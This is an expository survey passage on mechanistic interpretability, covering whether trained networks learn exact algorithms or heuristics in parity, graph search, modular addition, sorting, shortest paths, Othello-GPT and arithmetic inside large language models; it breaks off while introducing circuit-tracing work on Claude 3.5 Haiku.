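For 100 bits, the typical signal is therefore less than 0.00001. If training includes some random noise, as in their analysis, the noise overwhelms the signal and the weights change almost at random. Yet a network with one hidden layer of k + 1 neurons can compute the parity exactly. The data do not favour a heuristic either, since on random strings any rule that ignores one of the relevant bits is right only half the time. Parity therefore shows that training can fail even when the other two conditions hold.

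An earlier argument compares different parity tasks. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) considers all the parities that depend on some subset of d bits, and shows how little the gradient varies between them:

variance of the gradient ≤ G²/2<sup>d</sup>

G depends on the network but not on the target parity. For 30 bits, 2<sup>d</sup> is about a billion, so the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. Shoshani and Shamir point out that such arguments show only that every training method fails on some parity. Their own theorem applies to any particular parity, including the one that uses every bit.

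But their guarantee is weak for short strings. For a million training steps, it gives a meaningful bound only if the parity depends on about 250 bits or more. Real networks fail with far fewer bits. Zhou and Riis report that in the 2017 experiments, a standard network did no better than guessing at 30 bits.

Parity is easy for some methods. Solving a set of linear equations identifies the relevant bits, and the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the length of the string. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can also learn parity if the starting weights are specially designed for it. Having the model write down intermediate results also helps, according to *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024).

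The number of relevant bits also matters. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that when only k of n bits are relevant and a few labels are wrong, the number of steps any method needs grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. If the exponent were k itself, 50 bits would require about 125,000 steps for k = 3 and 15.6 billion for k = 6.

Transformers have a further difficulty with parity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) defines a string's **sensitivity** as the number of its bits that would change the answer if flipped. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so a string's sensitivity equals its length. For majority, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, most long strings have a sensitivity of zero. For example, flipping any one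 bit of 11110 still leaves more 1s than 0s.

Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some strings with zero sensitivity, meaning that flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged, once the strings are long enough. Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes it, so random weights have essentially no chance of computing parity for all lengths. The proof doesn't cover trained weights, but the networks they trained showed the same bias, learning majority and failing on parity.

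The theorem is a poor guide to what a transformer can learn on short inputs. It does not specify how long the strings have to be, and it rules out the function that repeats the first bit, which transformers learned reliably at moderate lengths in the same experiments.

A related explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) is that transformers can compute highly sensitive functions only with weights for which small changes greatly increase the error. In the paper's experiments, longer strings made the error more sensitive to weight changes for parity, but made little difference for majority.

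### Other graph tasks and standard networks

The theorems about connectivity rely on simplified networks. Even the standard transformer that Ye and colleagues tested differed from a language model, because it received the whole adjacency matrix at once and its attention used ReLU instead of softmax. Experiments by other researchers support the general distinction between what a network can express and what it learns, but they did not test the exact limit of 3ᴸ.

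*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers learned to search graphs when given suitable training examples, and that their internal circuits merged short paths into longer ones. The transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and neither using larger models nor allowing intermediate steps helped. The experiments did not settle whether much larger models would succeed.

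Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, used a different task, in which each network learned about a single graph. Each training example gave two nodes and whether a path led from the first to the second. The network then had to answer for new pairs. The edges had directions, so a path could lead from one node to another with no path back.

Four-layer transformers did well on low-dimensional grid graphs, and larger models did better. Transformers struggled on graphs made of many separate chains, and making the model larger did not help as much. Longer chains helped, probably because they gave the network more examples of each chain.

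Roy and Saparov suggest that grids are easier because a network can give each node a few coordinates, so that one node can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger than the other node's matching coordinate. But two coordinates per node are also enough for any number of separate chains. For example, the nodes in the chains A→B→C and D→E→F could have the coordinates (1,4), (2,5), (3,6) and (4,1), (5,2), (6,3). Since this simple exact solution exists for both types of graph, its existence cannot explain why the networks learned grids well but not chains.

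Training can also provably succeed. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied depth-first search, which moves from node to node along unexplored edges and goes back a step at a dead end. They proved that a two-layer transformer that writes down each move can learn this procedure from a single small graph, shown with its nodes renamed in every possible way, and then apply it to any graph with the same number of nodes. The proof fixes the first layer and part of the second in advance, so training has to find only the remaining weights.

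Their experiments show how long a heuristic can last even when the network eventually learns the algorithm. They tested a network on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. It soon chose correctly in every type of situation except one, where the current node had both an unexplored neighbour and an edge back to the node from which the search had arrived. The training graph has no such edges. The network kept making mistakes in these situations until it had trained for about 500 times as long on the same examples.

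## Taking small networks apart: modular addition, sorting, shortest paths and Othello

Researchers can study which procedure an ordinary trained network follows by training a small one on a task with a known algorithm, working out what each part does, and testing their description by intervening on the network. This is practical in small networks because researchers can examine every neuron and sometimes run every possible input.

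### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 6 = 4. A network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers with p = 59, which allows only 3,481 pairs of numbers.

The networks usually learned to represent each number n as a point on a circle:

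(cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. If k = 1, they are neighbours, and if k = 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A network typically uses several circles with different values of k.

The **Clock** procedure adds the two angles. To find the point at the combined angle, the network has to multiply coordinates:

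cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The **Pizza** procedure takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network doubles the midpoint's angle, which brings the two halves of the line together, and gives each answer this score:

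|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Three sums on a 12-hour clock, with k = 1, show how the procedures differ. The correct answer is 4 in each case, which is at 120°:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: midpoint's distance from the centre | Pizza: midpoint's angle, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 30° and 90° | 120° | 0.87 | 2 × 60° = 120° |
| 10 + 6 | 300° and 180° | 480° = 120° | 0.50 | 2 × 240° = 480° = 120° |
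| 11 + 5 | 330° and 150° | 480° = 120° | 0 | None |

The Pizza procedure fails on 11 + 5 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is also the centre, but the answer to 10 + 4 is 2, while the answer to 11 + 5 is 4.

No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but some nearly are, and these pairs produce very weak scores. Additional circles compensate. One of the networks used circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is only 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

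Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza procedure in a transformer whose attention they had held constant, and the Clock in one with ordinary attention. The Clock requires multiplying inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only an absolute value, which two neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Several tests distinguished the two networks:

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
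|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly small changes to the two numbers' points affect the scores. The effects are the same in the Pizza, which starts by averaging the points, but generally differ in the Clock. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mainly on the difference, as the Pizza formula predicts.

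The researchers also removed all but one circle from the number representations. Accuracy in the fixed-attention network fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. In the other network, accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

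The Pizza algorithm was unexpected, but it is a general procedure with a short description. When p is odd, its formula gives the correct answer the highest score for every pair of inputs. The network runs several imperfect copies of it, which together are much more accurate than a single copy.

Changing the network's width, like changing the type of attention, could switch it from one procedure to the other, and some networks learned neither.

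Zhong and colleagues ran every input and confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but did not explain how the neurons do it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses this by describing the neurons as carrying out numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a sum.

Later work questions how different the two procedures are. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both are approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 4 is the only whole number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations*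 (2025) is also cautious about the distinction, describing the two types of network only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas. The networks could compute the scores differently and still share a more abstract method, so whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how abstractly we describe them.

### Sorting without following insertion sort

The many exact algorithms for sorting pass through different intermediate states. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used these differences in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* to check whether a network follows the algorithm it was trained on.

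Insertion sort works from left to right, moving each new number past any larger numbers before it. Given 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, it swaps the 3 with the 6 and then with the 4, and stops when it reaches the 2. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a standard network from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms, on lists of 16 numbers. They trained it to predict both the final order and insertion sort's intermediate states.

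The error on the final order fell quickly, but the error on the intermediate states hardly fell. The researchers then passed the activations from each step through the network's output stage, much as the logit lens does. Of 64 lists, 13 came out fully sorted at step 3 and 32 at step 4. Insertion sort took 14 steps for five of the lists and 15 for the rest.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this shortcut learning, but the network's method is not necessarily a heuristic. The network could pass information between every pair of numbers at each step, so it could have counted how many numbers were smaller than each one, which gives each number's final place directly. The early answers are good evidence against insertion sort, but they don't show which method the network used instead.

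The researchers also designed a much more constrained network. It represents the list as a chain and can swap only neighbouring numbers. After each step, it must label the role of every position with one of six labels, such as "the number being inserted". It also receives the result of each comparison between neighbours instead of learning it. After training on lists of 16 numbers, this network correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers, and its labels matched those of insertion sort.

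This result also depended on directly training a separate component, which collects information from the whole list, to signal when an insertion is finished. Without this training, the network sorted none of the lists, even those of 16 numbers, although the information it needed was still available. The experiment shows that a network can carry out insertion sort, but the designers had built much of the algorithm into it.

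### Shortest paths and an error that testing missed

In other cases, training does find the reference algorithm. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node in a graph. It gives the starting node a distance of 0 and all others a very large number, then repeatedly updates each node v:

d(v) ← min [d(u) + w(u, v)]

The minimum covers the neighbours u of v, and w(u, v) is the length of the edge between them.

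*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-layer network to carry out two of these updates. The setup suited the task, since each layer already took a minimum over neighbours and training penalised unnecessary weights. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 200.

The network contained 18,240 connections between neurons. Removing each one in turn would have been slow, so MINAR estimates the effects instead. It compares a normal graph with a corrupted version that has different inputs, and gives each connection this score:

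score = (z′ − z) × slope

Here z and z′ are the sending neuron's activations on the normal and corrupted graphs, and the slope is how much the network's error changes with a small shift at the receiving neuron. MINAR then builds a circuit from complete paths through the highest-scoring connections.

The resulting circuit had 10 connections, the minimum that an earlier mathematical analysis had predicted. On its own, it had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the error to about 21,871. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the network's behaviour.

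He and colleagues found that the circuit took time to reach this form. The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the final 10 connections did not work on their own until about round 3,000. Until then, the network relied on a larger circuit. Researchers who examine a network as soon as its score stops improving may find a more complicated mechanism than it would have after more training.

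In a second experiment, a network also had to report which nodes it could reach from the start within two steps. The reference algorithm, breadth-first search, spreads a mark from each node to its neighbours. The trained network instead reused its distance calculation:

output = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × d

Here d is the network's internal value for the shortest distance. The output is positive, meaning that the node is reachable, when d is below about 9. Unreachable nodes keep their very large starting distance, so this rule classified all the test nodes correctly, even though the test graphs were much larger than the training graphs.

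The rule is still a heuristic, because a node at the end of a long enough edge is reachable but has a value of d above 9. The network got a perfect test score despite this error, but its formula shows both the error and the kind of graph that would trigger it.

### Comparing learned weights with compiled ones

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) instead write the exact algorithm directly into a network's weights, which they call neural compilation. This gives them a correct network to compare with a trained one. They studied Bellman–Ford, breadth-first search and depth-first search, using networks that pass information along a graph by attention.

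All three algorithms reached about 99% accuracy on graphs of the sizes used in training. On larger graphs, average accuracy was:

| | Breadth-first search | Bellman–Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on intermediate states and answers | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Trained on answers alone | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

Depth-first search follows one path at a time, so its records of intermediate states are longer and more complicated than those for breadth-first search. To test whether the records caused the difference in accuracy, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained a network on breadth-first search with one neighbour explored at a time, and it still scored 92.9%. Simplifying the records for depth-first search left accuracy at 11.7%. They suggest that gradient descent best learns algorithms that take few steps and do many things in parallel, which would also fit the sorting result.

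They then examined how closely the trained networks' internal computations resembled the reference algorithms. Their measures included how well a network predicted the algorithm's intermediate states and how well its attention matched that of the compiled network. For breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, the attention was slightly similar in the first steps and then diverged. Overall, a network's accuracy was not strongly related to its resemblance to the reference algorithm.

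A mismatch with one compiled network does not prove that a trained network uses a heuristic, because different weights can carry out the same algorithm. The standard design also has no natural place to add up distances during the attention steps, and Saldyt and Kambhampati found that a surprising amount of the computation happened in the final output stage. A study by He and colleagues recovered Bellman–Ford from a network whose design closely matched that algorithm. Together, the two studies suggest that a network's design and training strongly affect whether it learns the expected algorithm.

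### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a larger network whose mechanism researchers have studied in more detail. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying Othello-like games, separates such rules into an update rule U and a validation rule V:

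board after move t = U(move t, board after move t − 1)

legal next moves = V(board after move t)

The reference algorithm applies U once for every move so far, then applies V to the resulting board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the moves already played. The network, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million weights, was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

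The researchers could read the board from the network's activations only with probes that were themselves small neural networks. Linear probes, which add up weighted activations, did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was about 75% accurate, while one for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6%.

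Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that such scores should be compared with a floor, the accuracy achievable from simple information in the input. Nanda and colleagues included such a floor. Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game was right 61.8% of the time. A stricter floor would also use the list of squares already played, since those squares can never be empty again.

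Interventions provide stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour in the network's internal representation by adding the probe's direction to the activations, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results with boards that no legal game could produce. The part of the network that chooses moves therefore works on some positions that could not have appeared in training.

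Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked whether the network held a second copy of the board elsewhere. They removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than chance. Other networks also learn the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering it from seven language models trained on Othello.

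The internal board does not explain all of Othello-GPT's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it computes the complete board, and it does so more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules when few empty squares remain and most of them are legal moves.

### A rule for one column

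Researchers can find an accurate board inside the network without knowing how the network computes it. Finding the empty squares is easy because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes how attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares earlier moves have filled. A disc's colour is harder to compute because it can change many times.

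*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces part of this calculation to neuron L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1, counting from zero). If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". These squares form a column. If the move captured the discs below A4, they now belong to the player who just moved, so "yours" is correct from the other player's point of view.

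But a move to A4 may instead capture discs in another direction and leave this column unchanged. The case study followed the neuron through 50 games:

| State of B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | Neuron L1N421 | Effect on the internal board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are "yours" | 37 | Active | Correct |
| At least one is empty | 6 | Silent | Correct |
| Both are occupied, but at least one is "mine" | 7 | Active | Wrong |

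The neuron is inactive in the second case because the network checks for empty squares. If nobody has played on B4, another neuron, L0N377, becomes active and suppresses L1N421. Three attention heads carry the information about B4 to L0N377. The case study did not trace the corresponding check for C4.

In the seven games where the neuron misfired, later layers corrected the error. In one game, the network represented B4 and C4 as "yours" in layer 2, ambiguously in layer 3 and correctly by layer 4.

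The rule is a heuristic because it depends on whether the squares are occupied but not on who owns them. It is one of many influences, and in the first game examined it accounted for 20–25% of a change in the network's representation of C4 between two layers. This estimate comes from tracing the contributions of weights and activations, which is weaker evidence than removing the neuron would provide. The case study suggests that the network computes the board state by combining many similar rules, but does not test this.

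### Neurons that match board patterns

The same research project studied how the network computes legal moves from the board. A move to a given square is legal if at least one of 15 to 18 patterns is present, each a line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns across the whole board.

The project found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that each respond to a small set of these patterns, all of which make the same move legal. Each neuron had an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. This score combines the share of the neuron's activations that are correct with the share of relevant positions that activate it, and a perfect detector scores 1. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% with a threshold of 0.9 and looser conditions on which neurons counted.

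Ablation showed that the network uses these neurons, but the effects were small in layers 3 to 6. Removing one there lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. In the final layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15%, so the neurons there lower the probability of their moves. They may help spread probability evenly, as training on random legal moves requires.

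In a larger test, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the board state. In layer 5, trees with at most four successive checks explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's predictions mostly unchanged, while removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

They also removed all the neurons whose trees matched one particular pattern. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of a move there fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do much of what their trees describe. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

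### The dispute over whether these are heuristics

The project's best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics, although it could not rule out that the network also contains a single succinct algorithm. The evidence for heuristics is strongest in how the network calculates the board, where individual rules, such as the one for A4, give wrong results that other rules correct.

The case for heuristics is weaker for the choice of legal moves. Each of the 1,036 patterns makes a move legal, so a network with a perfect detector for every pattern would be applying the exact rule. An ordinary program would make the same checks by looping over the squares and directions. A network that makes them all at once can look like a collection of unrelated rules, so a large number of detectors is not evidence of heuristics. The imperfect detectors, the gaps in their coverage and the occasional illegal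 moves are better evidence.

Another reply is that Othello-GPT may have too few layers to use a neater method. The reference algorithm needs the complete board from the previous move to work out which discs a move captures. But a transformer processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the board after move 20 is complete only at layer 5, the network cannot use it in layers 1 to 5 to compute the board after move 21. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to work with unfinished versions of earlier boards, which may be why it relies on rules that are only probably right.

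This argument does not rule out a neater method. Othello on a fixed board is a finite automaton, so by the theorem of Liu and colleagues, some transformer can track the board exactly with relatively few layers. But an 8-by-8 board can be filled in up to 3<sup>64</sup> ways, about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and the exact solution might need far more neurons than Othello-GPT has. If so, the heuristics result from the network's limited size and depth, and more training would not remove them.

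Some later evidence counts against the idea that single neurons follow readable rules. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposed that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those that changed the disc's colour. A simple version of this account predicted the colours after the attention stage with 81.8% accuracy. This account is closer to the reference algorithm, which also starts from the previous board, but Maar describes it as a rough approximation.

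The next step is to change the colours of the captured discs. Maar identified neurons that seemed to do this for particular lines of discs, then removed all the other neurons in each position. If the remaining neurons carried out the rules, the network should still have marked the right discs as captured. It did no better than it did with every neuron removed, except in later layers where many neurons remained. Maar calls this mild evidence against interpretable single-neuron rules. He warns that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code may have contained an error.

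Singh and colleagues' results are compatible with this failure. The clearest neurons they found were in layers 5 and 6, which mainly identify legal moves, while the earlier layers seemed to build the board in a more distributed way. The A4 rule could be part of how the network builds the board, but not a typical part.

### Where Othello-GPT makes mistakes

Maar found that the network's first choice was illegal in only 0.007% of predictions on 1,024 games, close to the original figure. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, instead added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves. This total rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The figures are compatible because a network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. But a program that picks moves at random according to these probabilities will break the rules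 much more often than 0.007% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish between moves to occupied squares, moves that trap no discs and moves that would be legal only for the other player. A simpler detector, which measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, gave an illegal move a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

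Othello-GPT's behavior also depends on the games used to train it. Cao and colleagues describe tests by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games instead of random ones. It sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal moves, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Taxi networks trained on efficient routes differed in a similar way from those trained on random walks.

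### What small networks reveal about larger ones

These studies establish that ordinary training can produce exact algorithms, unexpected algorithms and heuristics that correct one another, but they cannot show how common each is in larger systems. In the modular addition experiments, changing the attention or the width was enough to change the procedure the network learned, so a result from one network may not apply even to a similar one trained on the same task.

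Othello-GPT may also be unusually large for its task. It has 25 million weights and only 1,036 patterns to detect, so it can store many separate rules. A smaller network might have to use more general rules, and a deeper network might be able to track the board more directly.

The method depends on knowing what to look for. Researchers could train probes for Othello because they can compute the true board after every move, and they could recognise the Bellman–Ford circuit because they knew the formula. Nobody has a reference algorithm or a complete list of the relevant variables for most of what a large language model does, though arithmetic is one of the exceptions.

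Circuits also become harder to read when a network performs several tasks. He and colleagues applied MINAR to a network with nearly 100,000 connections, trained on seven graph problems. Its test accuracy ranged from 36% on depth-first search to 98% on breadth-first search. They found that related tasks shared many connections, but each circuit they compared had hundreds, too many to write out as a formula like the one for reachability.

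## Arithmetic inside large language models

A language model produces text one **token** at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a number. When a general-purpose model answers "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps, it must do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. The reference algorithm is the method children learn at school, which works through the columns from right to left. Because 8 is larger than 6, the ones column borrows from the tens column and gives 16 − 8 = 8. The tens column then borrows from the hundreds column and gives 11 − 6 = 5. This leaves 1 in the hundreds column, so the answer is 158. Researchers who have looked for a procedure like this inside language models have mostly found other methods.

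### The circuit for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which Meta released in 2024. Llama3-8B treats every whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt "226-68=" is four tokens long and the answer is one token.

To find the circuit, they ran the model on 226 − 68 and patched in one component's activation at a time from another problem, such as 21 + 17. They measured the effect on both answers, 158 and 38:

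effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

P is a probability before the replacement, and P\* is the same probability after it. The effect is large if the replacement makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

Few attention heads mattered for the arithmetic. Three of them copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then processed this information. A probe could extract the correct answer with high accuracy only at this position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

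Nikankin and colleagues then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. They calculated faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (S<sub>circuit</sub> − S<sub>nothing</sub>) / (S<sub>model</sub> − S<sub>nothing</sub>)

S is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. "Nothing" means that every component has its average activation. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. The correct answer can score just below another number, so this average doesn't mean that the circuit alone got 96% of problems right. The test also used only problems that the full model had answered correctly.

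The circuit still contained whole layers of neurons. Patching neurons one at a time showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of about 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

### Sorting the neurons into heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active and found patterns that a person could recognise. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. They defined five types of heuristic:

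| Type | Example of a rule | Does it apply to 226 − 68? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| Remainder | The first number is even | Yes |
| Digit pattern | The tens digit of the answer is 5 | Yes |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | No |
| Several results | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 (division only) | No |

A rule for answers between 150 and 159 and a rule for answers ending in 8 would together identify 158, because only 158 satisfies both, although no single rule in the table identifies it. If enough such rules were always correct, combining them would give an exact method. Llama3-8B got 96% of subtractions and 84% of multiplications right, so its rules are not that reliable.

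A program matched neurons to rules. If a rule covered 1,000 problems, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems that activated the neuron most and accepted a match if the rule covered at least 600 of them. It classified 91% of the top neurons this way. The threshold is fairly lenient, and the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, so the figure shows that most of the top neurons roughly fit a readable rule, not that they follow one exactly.

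The researchers ran two ablation tests to check whether the model depends on these heuristics. In the first, they removed all the neurons for one heuristic and tested the model on problems where it applied and problems where it did not. Accuracy on the first group, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29%, and for most heuristics it fell less on the second group. In the second test, for each problem, they removed neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply.

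In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of applicable heuristics does not seem to be the cause of the errors. The correct answers to those problems received less total support, because neurons failed to respond when their rule applied or raised the correct answer's score too little. The difference in support was small, so it only partly explains the errors.

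A bag of heuristics might also be left over from early training, or might have replaced an earlier method. The researchers checked this in Pythia-6.9B, which has public copies from different points in its training. They examined copies from step 23,000, when its arithmetic first became reasonably good, to step 143,000. The heuristics in the finished model appeared gradually, and at each earlier point they accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution from heuristics. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers therefore found no sign of a competing method, though even the finished model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

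Language models seem to use the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models and found a shared set of important neurons. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations may already contain the answer, so the result shows that these neurons control the output but not what went wrong earlier in the computation.

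### Addition as rotation

Listing what neurons respond to doesn't explain how they come to respond. For example, a neuron that is active for answers between 150 and 180 needs at least a rough value for 226 − 68 to respond correctly to that problem. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

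They found that the activations for a number a follow a generalised **helix**, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a fixed table of weights, and T is how far one can count before returning to the same point on a circle. Each number has nine values, two for each of the four circles and one for the line.

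The proposed method of addition is the Clock procedure from small networks trained on modular addition, in which the network adds angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Circle (T) | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
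| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The answer is 95 |

The last circle would be enough if its angles were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. The smaller circles separate neighbours much more clearly. The straight line is also imprecise. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using only their positions along a line fitted to GPT-J's activations, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

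Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing the activation for that number. Inserting the true activation for the right number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Inserting the helix's nine-value approximation of that activation raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect.

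In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step of the Clock, the calculation that combines the two helices.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea that it separates the last digit from the size of the answer. When it gave a wrong number, the number was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Three of the helix's four circles do not distinguish numbers ten apart, such as 85 and 95. The errors probably arise when the model turns the helix into an answer rather than from a failure to carry, because answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the ones digits added up to more than ten.

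### Two paths for 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar division in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how the features affected one another on a given input, then tested the result by changing activations in the original model.

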